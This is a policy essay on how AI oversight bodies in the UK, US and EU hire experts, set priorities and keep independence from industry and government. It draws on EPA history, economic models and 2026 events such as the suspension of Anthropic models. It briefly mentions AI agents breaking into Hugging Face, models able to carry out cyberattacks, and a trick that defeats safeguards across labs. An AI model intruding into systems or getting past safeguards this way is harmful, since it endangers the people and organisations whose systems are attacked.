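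The British salary of about $193,000 includes a special allowance for technical skills but is still no higher than the ordinary American pay ceiling, so higher individual salaries cannot be the main reason for UK AISI's lead over CAISI. UK AISI can afford many more people, and AI developers in London may also pay less than those in San Francisco.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written before Delescluse's appointment, attributes the struggles to low pay, slow hiring and pressure to represent every member state. The European Commission (2026) names 14 member states in its guidance on national balance, but promises to recruit strictly on merit and to reserve no post for any nationality. A capable candidate is more likely to object to the length of the contract. In a call that closed on 8 September, the European Commission (2026) offered contract staff at the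 AI Office one year initially, with extensions up to a total of six years.

### The attempt to give CAISSI more money

The US Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISSI. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) would do so. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill with colleagues from both parties on 18 June 2026.

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the centre could receive $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice its present appropriation. The commerce secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring rules and pay each up to the Vice President's official salary, about $290,000. The secretary would also have to tell Congress every year which skills the centre lacked. The law would expire after five years.

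The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte himself considers $20 million insufficient, and at the same meeting he proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the limit of 15 experts. He withdrew both amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes his explanation that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Two people familiar with the discussions also gave Transformer a procedural reason: bills may not exceed the House Appropriations Committee's funding ceiling, currently $20 million.

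Obernolte had already used the larger figure in the Great American AI Act, a draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives the amount as $100 million a year for three years. Because the draft would also override some state AI laws, it lost much of its Democratic support, and he and Trahan divided it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought the House might vote on a combined bill in December.

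In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a package that would give the centre $100 million a year, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). They have until 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins and unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They could reintroduce the bill with or without its limits on state law.

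H.R. 9363 would authorise spending on CAISSI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that federal funding expires after 11 December and that negotiators are discussing a stopgap of about three months. Stopgaps usually keep agencies' funding at its previous level, so CAISSI's would probably stay the same until spring.

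This shortage is hard to blame on capture. Kratsios and OpenAI both favour more money for the centre, as do the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, also argues that the centre needs more capacity. Firms could still be lobbying against the money in private, but the budget rules and the dispute over state laws offer ordinary explanations for the delay.

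### Why officials learn, and why they don't

A larger budget pays for more staff but doesn't ensure that they master the subject. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) model when officials will make the effort. Expertise in their model takes work to acquire and is valuable mainly inside the government. Officials who care about policy will acquire it, but only if they expect to stay long enough to use it and to have a say in what the government does. Officials who don't care about policy have no reason to acquire it, even if their jobs are secure.

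In a simplified version, an official will learn if

years in post × share of decisions she influences × value to her of a year's influence ≥ cost of learning

Suppose an official at an oversight body values a year of full influence at $20,000, and learning to judge safety tests would take effort that she values at $50,000. If she expects to stay five years and influence 80 per cent of the relevant decisions, learning is worth $80,000 to her, so she learns. If she expects the same influence but plans to leave after two years, it is worth only $32,000. If she stays five years but influences only 30 per cent of decisions, it is worth $30,000. In both of the last two cases she is better off not learning, and a pay rise that she would receive either way does not change that.

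CAISSI's staff have had reason to doubt that their leadership is stable and that their work influences decisions. The centre lost a director within days of his appointment in April, and in October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported plans to move three senior officials. CAISSI seems to have done testing before the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

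UK AISI cannot give orders either, but its staff have better reason than CAISSI's to think their work matters. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISSI found. The difference may be partly due to UK AISI's larger team.

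The EU AI Office has legal powers, but its staff on one-year contracts cannot count on staying. Jimmy Farrell, a European AI policy specialist at Pour Demain, told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

Gailmard and Patty's argument applies less well to skills that developers also want. An engineer may learn to test models even if her agency ignores her, because the skill will help her get her next job. She has less reason to learn what only the agency needs, such as how to turn a test result into an order that courts will uphold, or which of a developer's past assurances proved wrong.

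Their remedy also has a political drawback, because a legislature that wants expert officials has to give some power to people with strong views about policy. In AI, these might be people who joined the agency because they fear a catastrophe or want their country to win a technological race. The remedy also conflicts with Laffont and Tirole's finding that a legislature may protect against capture by giving an agency less discretion. For example, officials who only apply a fixed computing threshold have little reason to understand the models above and below it.

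### Hiring people from the developers

Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. Paul Christiano, CAISSI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Simon Möller, who leads AI safety work in the EU unit, came from Google. Wout Schellaert did safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission in early 2025, and has since left the Commission.

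An oversight body that refused to hire former AI company employees would lose some of its best testers, but if it hired nobody else, it might adopt the industry's assumptions or go easy on firms that its staff hope to join. Araujo and colleagues describe the first safety institutes' closeness to industry as productive but a possible threat to their impartiality. Former employees can also be severe critics, since they know where a company's tests are weak. Officials cannot infer much about someone's loyalty from an old employer, so they should worry more about a whole team coming from the same few companies.

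Some expertise is available outside AI developers. UK AISI's interim director, for example, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Government laboratories employ specialists in biological weapons, and security agencies employ people who break into computer networks. These specialists know what a real attacker would need but may not know how to get a model to show its full ability. A specialist and a former developer employee could together do work that neither could do alone, and each would have some ability to question the other.

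### Special pay scales

American bank regulators offer a precedent for higher pay. In 1989 Congress exempted the federal banking agencies from the ordinary government pay scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. This helps them compete for economists and examiners, although they still pay much less than large banks do.

H.R. 9363 would do something similar for 15 people. An engineer who could earn $600,000 at a developer now gives up about $400,000 a year to take a government salary of $200,000. At a salary of $290,000, she would give up $310,000. The higher salary would be enough for someone willing to give up $350,000 for public service, but not for someone willing to give up only $250,000. It would also reduce the financial reward for pleasing a future employer by almost a quarter.

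Matching the developers would be far more expensive.

| Salary | Cost of 15 experts | Cost of 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $3 million | $20 million |
| $290,000 | $4.4 million | $29 million |
| $600,000 | $9 million | $60 million |

At $20 million a year, the centre could not employ 100 experts even at the ordinary salary, because nothing would be left for computing power or other staff. With $100 million, it could pay 100 people the special rate and have $71 million left. Obernolte wants both to enlarge the budget and to remove the limit on experts, and each change would achieve much less without the other.

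Higher pay does not prevent capture. The two banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s could already set their own salaries. Better-paid staff may be better at detecting a problem, but their leaders can still ignore it.

### Tours of duty and secondments

Kratsios wants talented people to come to CAISSI for "tours of duty", short periods of public service. Short tours suit a field in which knowledge quickly goes out of date. An engineer who left a developer three years ago may never have worked with the kind of agents that broke into Hugging Face. Short tours might also attract people who would accept two years of lower pay but refuse a permanent government job.

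But a body with high turnover is always training people. Suppose a new tester takes six months to become fully useful and is half as productive until then. If testers stay for two years, they spend a quarter of that time learning, so a body with 40 posts has the equivalent of at most 35 experienced testers. If they stay for six years, it has the equivalent of more than 38. Short tours also give people little reason to acquire knowledge that only the government needs, as Gailmard and Patty's model implies, and mean that people apply for their next job sooner.

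A body could limit these losses by keeping some permanent staff to maintain the tests, remember what each developer had promised and sign the final judgements, while staff on short tours brought recent technical knowledge. This would also keep decisions about acceptable risk away from the people most likely to be looking for work at a developer. But it only works if the permanent staff are skilled enough to disagree with those on short tours, so some of the special salaries would have to go to permanent staff.

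Seconding scientists from universities is cheaper, because they keep their university posts and the government covers a university salary. They also have jobs to return to, so they depend less on developers' goodwill, although developers may fund their laboratories. They may have less experience with the most capable models, which companies build and run.

H.R. 9363 would require the secretary to consider, in an annual report, fellowships and temporary assignments from other departments or from outside government. It would also allow staff exchanges with similar institutes in other countries, except foreign adversaries. An American tester could then learn from UK AISI's larger team without first working for a developer. A separate US Senate bill, S. 3952, has one section on wider authority to hire technical experts and another on certifying and auditing temporary fellows. These checks matter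 because a fellow may still own shares in a developer or have a job offer from one.

### Public computing resources

Special salaries and secondments help an oversight body compete for existing experts. Public computing resources could increase the number of experts who have never depended on a developer. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June to put the National AI Research Resource into law. The programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. Obernolte said that without it, advanced research might take place only behind closed doors at large companies.

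Public computers would let a university group study how safety training fails in open models, or develop tests that an oversight body could later use. They would not give the group access to a developer's unreleased models, and the programme would take years to produce experienced testers. Some of its students would join developers, which would still pay more, but the programme could reduce the shortage because it would train people faster than existing laboratories can.

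An oversight body could also use public computing power directly. If a public facility covered the $2 million a year that ten evaluations cost in the earlier example, the body could pay for almost seven more experts at $290,000 each. This would help most with open models, which the body can run on any suitable machine. Developers usually keep closed models on their own computers, so testers would still need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

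### What technical staff may overlook

More engineers will not necessarily give an oversight body a broader view of the risks. The EU safety unit is strong in cybersecurity, so it is probably better at finding hacking risks than at judging whether a chatbot manipulates people. After the Hugging Face break-in, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. According to Dagens PS, she wants enforcement to follow the full range of risks rather than the headlines. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts similarly thought the first safety institutes might neglect fairness and bias.

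Technical staff can also turn a political disagreement into an argument about measurement. Suppose a model finds flaws in hospital software, which would help both the people who repair the software and criminals who want to attack it. Engineers can estimate how often the model finds a usable flaw, but they cannot determine from that number how much risk patients should bear for the sake of better software. If everyone in the room is an engineer, the meeting may be spent debating whether the success rate is 30 or 35 per cent, although they would face the same choice either way.

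Developers may welcome a debate confined to technical detail, because they have the most engineers and can usually win it. Patients' groups and hospital managers would find it hard to take part. But a body without engineers would have no reliable estimate of the risk and might have to accept the developer's. Oversight bodies therefore need engineers to measure the risk and people with other training to help decide whether it is acceptable.

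The European Commission points out that the EU AI Office already employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only about 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its safety unit, so the office is more likely to have too few engineers than too many. UK AISI and CAISSI were set up as technical institutions and lack non-technical specialists instead. They could bring in such specialists for particular cases, such as a hospital manager for the software example, without giving up any of their few technical posts.

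## How priorities are set without technical knowledge

An official who cannot judge risks directly still has to decide what her staff will work on. She can pick the risk that is in the news, the one people complain about, or the one that is easiest to understand or to measure. Each criterion is somewhat informative, but each leads her to overlook certain dangers. A firm or campaign group that knows how she chooses can also influence her choice.

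### Risks in the news

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this habit can spread a belief through a whole society, a process it calls an availability cascade. After an alarming event, people who know little about the danger take other people's alarm as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Both reactions make the danger more prominent in public debate, so it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely.

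Suppose officials speak in turn about a model that is safe, and each has read a separate report with a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the first two say that their reports call the model dangerous, a third whose report calls it safe should still side with them, because she knows of two reports against her one. The fourth official learns nothing new from her agreement, so he makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him. There is a 9 per cent chance that the first two reports are both wrong, in which case a hundred officials will agree that the model is dangerous even though nearly 70 of them have read a report that calls it safe.

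Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. A company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there by 1953. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found contamination but did not consider it threatening. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising protests, and the state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense. Two years later the New York Times reported on its front page a leaked study of chromosome damage among residents, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that month. The study had not been peer reviewed, and scientists later discredited it.

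Congress passed the Superfund law later in 1980, with $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved that Love Canal's contamination posed a significant risk to anyone, though this doesn't prove that the site was safe. The publicity was also not the only cause of the law, since the EPA had started drafting one before the 1978 coverage. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems officials have long ignored. A cascade can explain why concern grew so quickly, but it can start whether the danger is real or imaginary.

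### Complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators examine samples of an agency's work for problems. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and organised groups ways to complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, which take less of its time and alert it to problems that matter to its supporters.

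An AI oversight body can use complaints in the same way. A job applicant whom a faulty hiring program keeps rejecting may notice a problem that no official has thought to look for. But victims complain only if they know they have been harmed and can trace the harm to AI. Officials are also more likely to hear them if they are organised. Suppose 200 writers complain each month that a model copies their work. The same model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, but nobody complains about that, because the few users who have noticed wanted the advice. An office that divides its time by the number of complaints will spend none on the virus advice.

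Complaints also make it hard to compare problems, as Morgenstern (1987) explains in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, drawing on his experience as head of the agency's policy analysis office. A homeowner who wanted the EPA to clean up a nearby waste site did not care that other sites had scored higher on its hazard ranking. A company that wanted relief from an air pollution rule was unmoved by the rule's health benefits. Each petitioner cared about one programme, and few outsiders saw why the agency needed to weigh programmes against each other.

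### Subjects everyone understands

In his satirical book *Parkinson's Law* (1957), the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson described a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in two and a half minutes because hardly anyone understands reactors and nobody wants to admit it. The committee then spends 45 minutes on a bicycle shed, since every member can picture a shed and has an opinion about its roof. According to Parkinson's "law of triviality", the time spent on an item falls as the amount of money at stake rises.

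The mechanism he describes is plausible for an AI oversight body, although his joke is not evidence for it. The body's board might have to approve both the wording of a label for AI-generated pictures and a method for testing whether a model can hack into a power station. Every member can help improve the label, but if only one can follow the test method, the others may stay silent, and she may mistake their silence for agreement.

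### What is easy to measure

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If her employer rewards measured results, she works harder at the tasks that produce them, but takes some of that effort from her other tasks, which may matter more.

Suppose a safety tester works 40 hours a week. She spends x hours running a standard test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and y hours searching for dangers that nobody has thought of. Her manager can count the standard tests but cannot tell a careful search that found nothing from an idle afternoon. The value of her week to the public, in dollars, is

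80x − x² + 120y − y²

The value is highest when an extra hour is worth the same on either task, so 80 − 2x = 120 − 2y. Since x + y = 40, she should spend 10 hours on the standard test and 30 on the search, which produces $3,400 of value. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to do anything else. If her manager offers even a small bonus for each standard test, she earns the most by running tests for all 40 hours, and the value falls to $1,600. The manager will record four times as much testing, but the public will lose more than half the benefit.

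Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus when an important part of a job is hard to measure. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The same reasoning applies to an agency if the legislature bases the agency's budget on the number of evaluations it completes.

The EPA's experience fits this model. Morgenstern reports that the agency had to revamp its management systems to get managers to pursue better health and a cleaner environment instead of the number of permits issued and inspections done. Some observers also thought that the EPA had begun to neglect ecological quality as it became better at quantifying human health effects.

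Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, suspect that AI safety researchers have a similar bias. A researcher can identify a violent or obscene answer from the text alone, but may have to follow a user through many conversations to detect growing dependence on a chatbot. Academics also need to publish, which makes problems that yield quick results more attractive. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this explanation rests heavily on their own perception and needs further study.

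### The EPA compares its risks

In 1986 the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, asked his staff to compare all the main environmental problems, including some outside the agency's powers. About 75 managers and experts worked on the resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987). They identified 31 problems and ranked each by four types of risk: cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and harm to "welfare", such as poor visibility or damage to materials. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls.

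The experts had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same group. Those 30 might have been a small part of the problem, or the EPA might have studied them first because they were the worst. After nine months, the experts were nevertheless confident that the differences in their rankings were real.

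No problem ranked high on all four types of risk, and none ranked low on all four. The table uses Morgenstern's summary to compare some of the rankings with the agency's own effort. It also compares the rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 that EPA Journal (1987) printed.

| Problem | Experts' estimate of risk | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
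| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Pesticides on food | High or medium overall | Medium | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks. The match with public opinion was imperfect, since chemical plant accidents came third in the polls but he lists accidental releases among the high risks that received little effort. EPA Journal puts accidental releases in a mixed or medium-to-low group, so two accounts from inside the agency disagree about how the experts ranked them.

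The EPA's priorities followed public opinion even though the agency employed toxicologists, engineers and ecologists. According to Morgenstern, managers asked these specialists about individual regulations but seldom about which problems deserved the most attention. Congress had also fixed much of the agenda by law, and GAO, its auditor, found that a dozen or so environmental statutes with different philosophies and standards left the agency little flexibility to set priorities by risk. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by the agency's outside science advisers, called the agency "reactive" because it carried out laws that Congress passed in response to public concerns. An AI agency could hire excellent testers and end up in the same position if its leaders or its legislature never ask them to compare risks.

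A mismatch between risk and effort is not always a mistake. Industrial water pollution posed a low remaining risk partly because the government had worked hard to control it, and the risk might have returned if the work had stopped. This reasoning does not apply to hazardous waste, where Morgenstern notes that risks looked low even without a long history of effort. The experts also did not study how cheaply the government could reduce each risk. Morgenstern strongly suspected that money would do more good in the neglected areas, but acknowledged that nobody had done the analysis.

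### Value judgements in expert rankings

The public and the experts were partly judging different things. In the polls, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 per cent thought toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, wrote about these figures in EPA Journal and observed that experts usually consider the total harm to society, while most people think about the harm to an individual. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, familiar, controllable and fairly shared, which the experts had deliberately left out.

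If a dump gives 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, and a household chemical gives 100 million people a 1 in 100,000 chance, the dump will cause about 10 cases and the chemical about 1,000. An expert who counts cases will rank the chemical 100 times higher, but each neighbour of the dump faces 1,000 times the risk that a user of the chemical does. Which deserves attention first depends on how much weight to give to fairness, and better data would not settle that.

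Comparing different kinds of harm raises the same difficulty. Morgenstern says the EPA does not know whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or a higher rate of stomach illness now. The task force avoided the problem by never adding up its four types of risk, but the science advisers who reviewed its work recommended that the agency give ecological risk as much importance as risk to human health. They accepted that setting priorities will always involve subjective judgements.

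In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) reply to Sunstein's proposals to give experts more influence over risk policy. They argue that decisions about risk also endorse one cultural vision of society over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They concede that hiding it might spare the law some bitter conflict, but they would prefer procedures that respect people's different outlooks and still produce rational policy. They admit that such procedures are difficult to devise.

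Political groups can also exploit a ranking. Opponents of strict rules later used *Unfinished Business* in their campaign to subject every environmental protection to cost-benefit analysis. The experts' estimates can still be useful. If engineers find that one model is ten times as likely as another to help a hacker, people with opposing values can all use that finding.

### How firms help to set the AI agenda

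A firm can easily help an official who relies on substitutes for technical judgement by giving her a number to track, a description of the problem, or a rule to copy. This is agenda-setting, the form of influence that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned most often.

An AI ethics researcher gave demographic diversity in generated text and images as an example of a misleading metric, saying that companies treat it as "the holy grail" of AI ethics. A company can count the women in a model's pictures of doctors and report a better figure for its next version, but that figure does not show whether employers use AI to reject women unfairly. The researcher thought that such measures distracted policymakers from jobs, economic inequality and who controls AI.

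The way companies frame AI regulation affects which questions seem relevant to policymakers. Interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers that America must avoid regulating general-purpose AI in order to win a race with China, or present safety and innovation as opposites. Competition with China may justify caution about a costly rule, but it does not help an official judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Companies can also narrow the discussion. The ethics researcher said that attention to generated text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses unexamined, and that developers disclaim responsibility when their models are used in those settings. A British policy expert mentioned workshops at which companies suggest to policymakers which harms are important.

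A firm can also supply the rule that officials will adopt unless someone persuades them to change it. Interviewees pointed to two examples: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. An executive at an American think tank thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want governments to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Companies have also urged governments to regulate individual uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, which would move much of the burden from developers to their customers.

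Suppose a developer's policy sets thresholds for biological weapons and hacking, and a regulator with three months to write a rule copies both. Later debate will probably be about whether the thresholds are too high or too low. Emotional dependence on chatbots may stay off the agenda even though nobody decided it was unimportant.

The former staffer compared debating technical questions with a developer to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can always add to.

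Wei and colleagues stress that voluntary commitments are not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. People who know the models may write a better threshold than an inexperienced official would. Safety groups and civil rights groups also propose metrics and draft rules, and they too emphasise the harms that concern them most. Unlike these groups, developers control the data that an official would need to check their proposals. Deciding whether developers' influence amounts to capture requires some view of which harms matter.

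### The dispute over which AI harms matter

People who prioritize catastrophic misuse or loss of control argue that the harm would be large and irreversible. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. The average is 10,000 deaths a year, even though nobody dies in most years, so an agency that waits for victims will act too late. A weakness can also affect several developers at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a trick that defeats one laboratory's safeguards and also works on similar systems elsewhere before any single laboratory's review can respond. But the probability of an attack is hard to estimate because there is no record of past ones. If the real chance is 1 in 100,000, the average falls to 100 deaths a year.

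Those who put discrimination and harm to workers first reply that these problems already have victims, many of whom have little power to protect themselves. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. The interviewee said that technology companies sometimes broke long-established rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Each year without enforcement made the lack of protection seem more normal. An opponent could answer that housing and employment agencies should handle such cases, leaving specialist AI testers for dangers that no other agency covers, but this works only if those agencies understand AI.

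Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that dependence on AI and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising, deserve attention as risks. They cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, so even a small loss of memory or critical thinking per person could be large in total. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading technical AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. They found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. Developers also gave these risks little attention in their technical documents from 2022 to 2025.

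The counts measure attention rather than importance. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, and psychologists who study dependence are unlikely to publish at machine-learning conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the subject gets considerable attention elsewhere in academia and in the media.

False information and discrimination or hate speech were the most popular of the safety topics they counted, well ahead of malicious use. This is some evidence against the common complaint that fear of catastrophe has crowded out work on discrimination. But the search had no separate category for loss of control, and a paper on hateful text may not help someone denied a flat by a program. So the complaint could still be true of regulators, or of kinds of discrimination that are harder to measure.

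An oversight body can recognise some wasted effort without settling this dispute, because people on every side should agree that a question is minor if no possible answer would change what anyone does. For example, if a model already fails a safety test so badly that the developer will not release it, measuring the failure more precisely changes nothing. A third survey of biased hiring also changes nothing if the evidence already justifies enforcement and nobody has started a case.

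### Agendas that changed in 2025 and 2026

The American testing centre's agenda changed in 2025. Mehta writes that it moved towards standards and innovation and concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. He connects this with President Trump replacing his predecessor's executive order on AI and with the deregulatory action plan that followed. The change of government is therefore the most likely cause. Firms may have lobbied for the new agenda, but Mehta offers no evidence that they did. The focus on demonstrable risks is also consistent with a tendency to prioritise what can be measured, although many people would rank those risks highly anyway.

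In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone worried about biological weapons could welcome this as focusing on the gravest dangers, while someone worried about discrimination could see it as neglect. Ministers made the decision openly, so voters at least knew whom to hold responsible.

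A vivid event, the Hugging Face break-in, may have influenced the EU AI Office's first requests for information in August 2026. The questions about outside evaluations and monitoring fit that explanation. But the office had only just gained its enforcement powers, so it might have written to developers that month anyway. The break-in also does not explain the requests about copyright. An official can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data without knowing how to test a model.

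## Protecting an oversight body from industry and from its own government

In 2026 the Trump administration replaced the leaders of the American testing centre, stopped its publications and drew some of its staff closer to the White House. Legislatures can give an agency legal protections against this kind of control, several of which also protect it from industry. But in June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down one of the best-known protections.

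### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre now called CAISSI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. A director who recently left a developer has a conflict of interest, and recusing himself from every decision on Anthropic would have kept Burns from doing much of the job. But Transformer partly attributes the removal to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. If that was the reason, the removal protected the centre only from Anthropic's influence.

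Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Only Transformer gives the June date, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) confirms that publication stopped and adds that in August Congress began asking why.

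Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*), but an official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so in November.

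The centre took its present name after Trump's order of 29 September. On 12 October CNA relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. The Associated Press story of 8 November about staff reporting informally to a White House office may concern the same arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

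Cairncross then lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying he lacked the credentials for the job. The White House also plans to fold his office into a new structure under two security councils, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Within about two months of the reported move, CAISSI's staff could not be sure who they would report to.

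Trump had meanwhile created another body with a role in AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

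On 3 December administration officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed dates for carrying it out, including the end of December for hiring external auditors. Reuters' report on the meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, does not mention CAISSI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that appointments such as Clayton's frame model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. In his view, this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

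### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, without any statutory process.

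CAISSI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, the former AI czar; Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff; Bessent; and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. CAISSI also played only a peripheral role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

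The presence of business leaders is a reason to ask about capture, but the known facts do not show whether it occurred. The government acted against Anthropic and then in its favour. A rival developer might have wanted the suspension, and Anthropic's customers might have wanted it lifted, but there is no public record of who asked for what. The reason for the suspension is also unclear. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links it to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. But according to Hindustan Times, the administration had also spent the spring responding to evidence that Mythos could carry out cyberattacks.

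A published assessment would have helped outsiders judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the order. The government must act within days if it discovers a serious danger, and a full hearing takes much longer. A statute could allow an emergency suspension that lapses after two weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons, with the details of any attack removed. The developer could then challenge those reasons in court, so a rival who had lobbied for the suspension would need a case that survived the challenge.

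### Lost independence or greater influence

Critics of the White House arrangement worry that officials will change or suppress inconvenient findings. Its defenders can point out that the centre had little influence where it was. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

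Suppose the centre finds ten serious flaws a year. As an obscure office in the Commerce Department, it reports all ten and the government acts on two. Under the White House, it plays down four and the government acts on three of the other six. The public is better off after the move because one more flaw is dealt with, even though the reports are less honest. But if the obscure office could also publish its findings, and customers, Congress or state regulators responded to another two flaws, four would be dealt with, one more than under the White House.

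The timing also counts against blaming the move for everything, since Burns lost his job six months before reports of the move appeared, and publication stopped four months before. The administration could do both while the centre was still formally part of a standards agency, so moving its officials back to the Commerce Department would restore little independence by itself.

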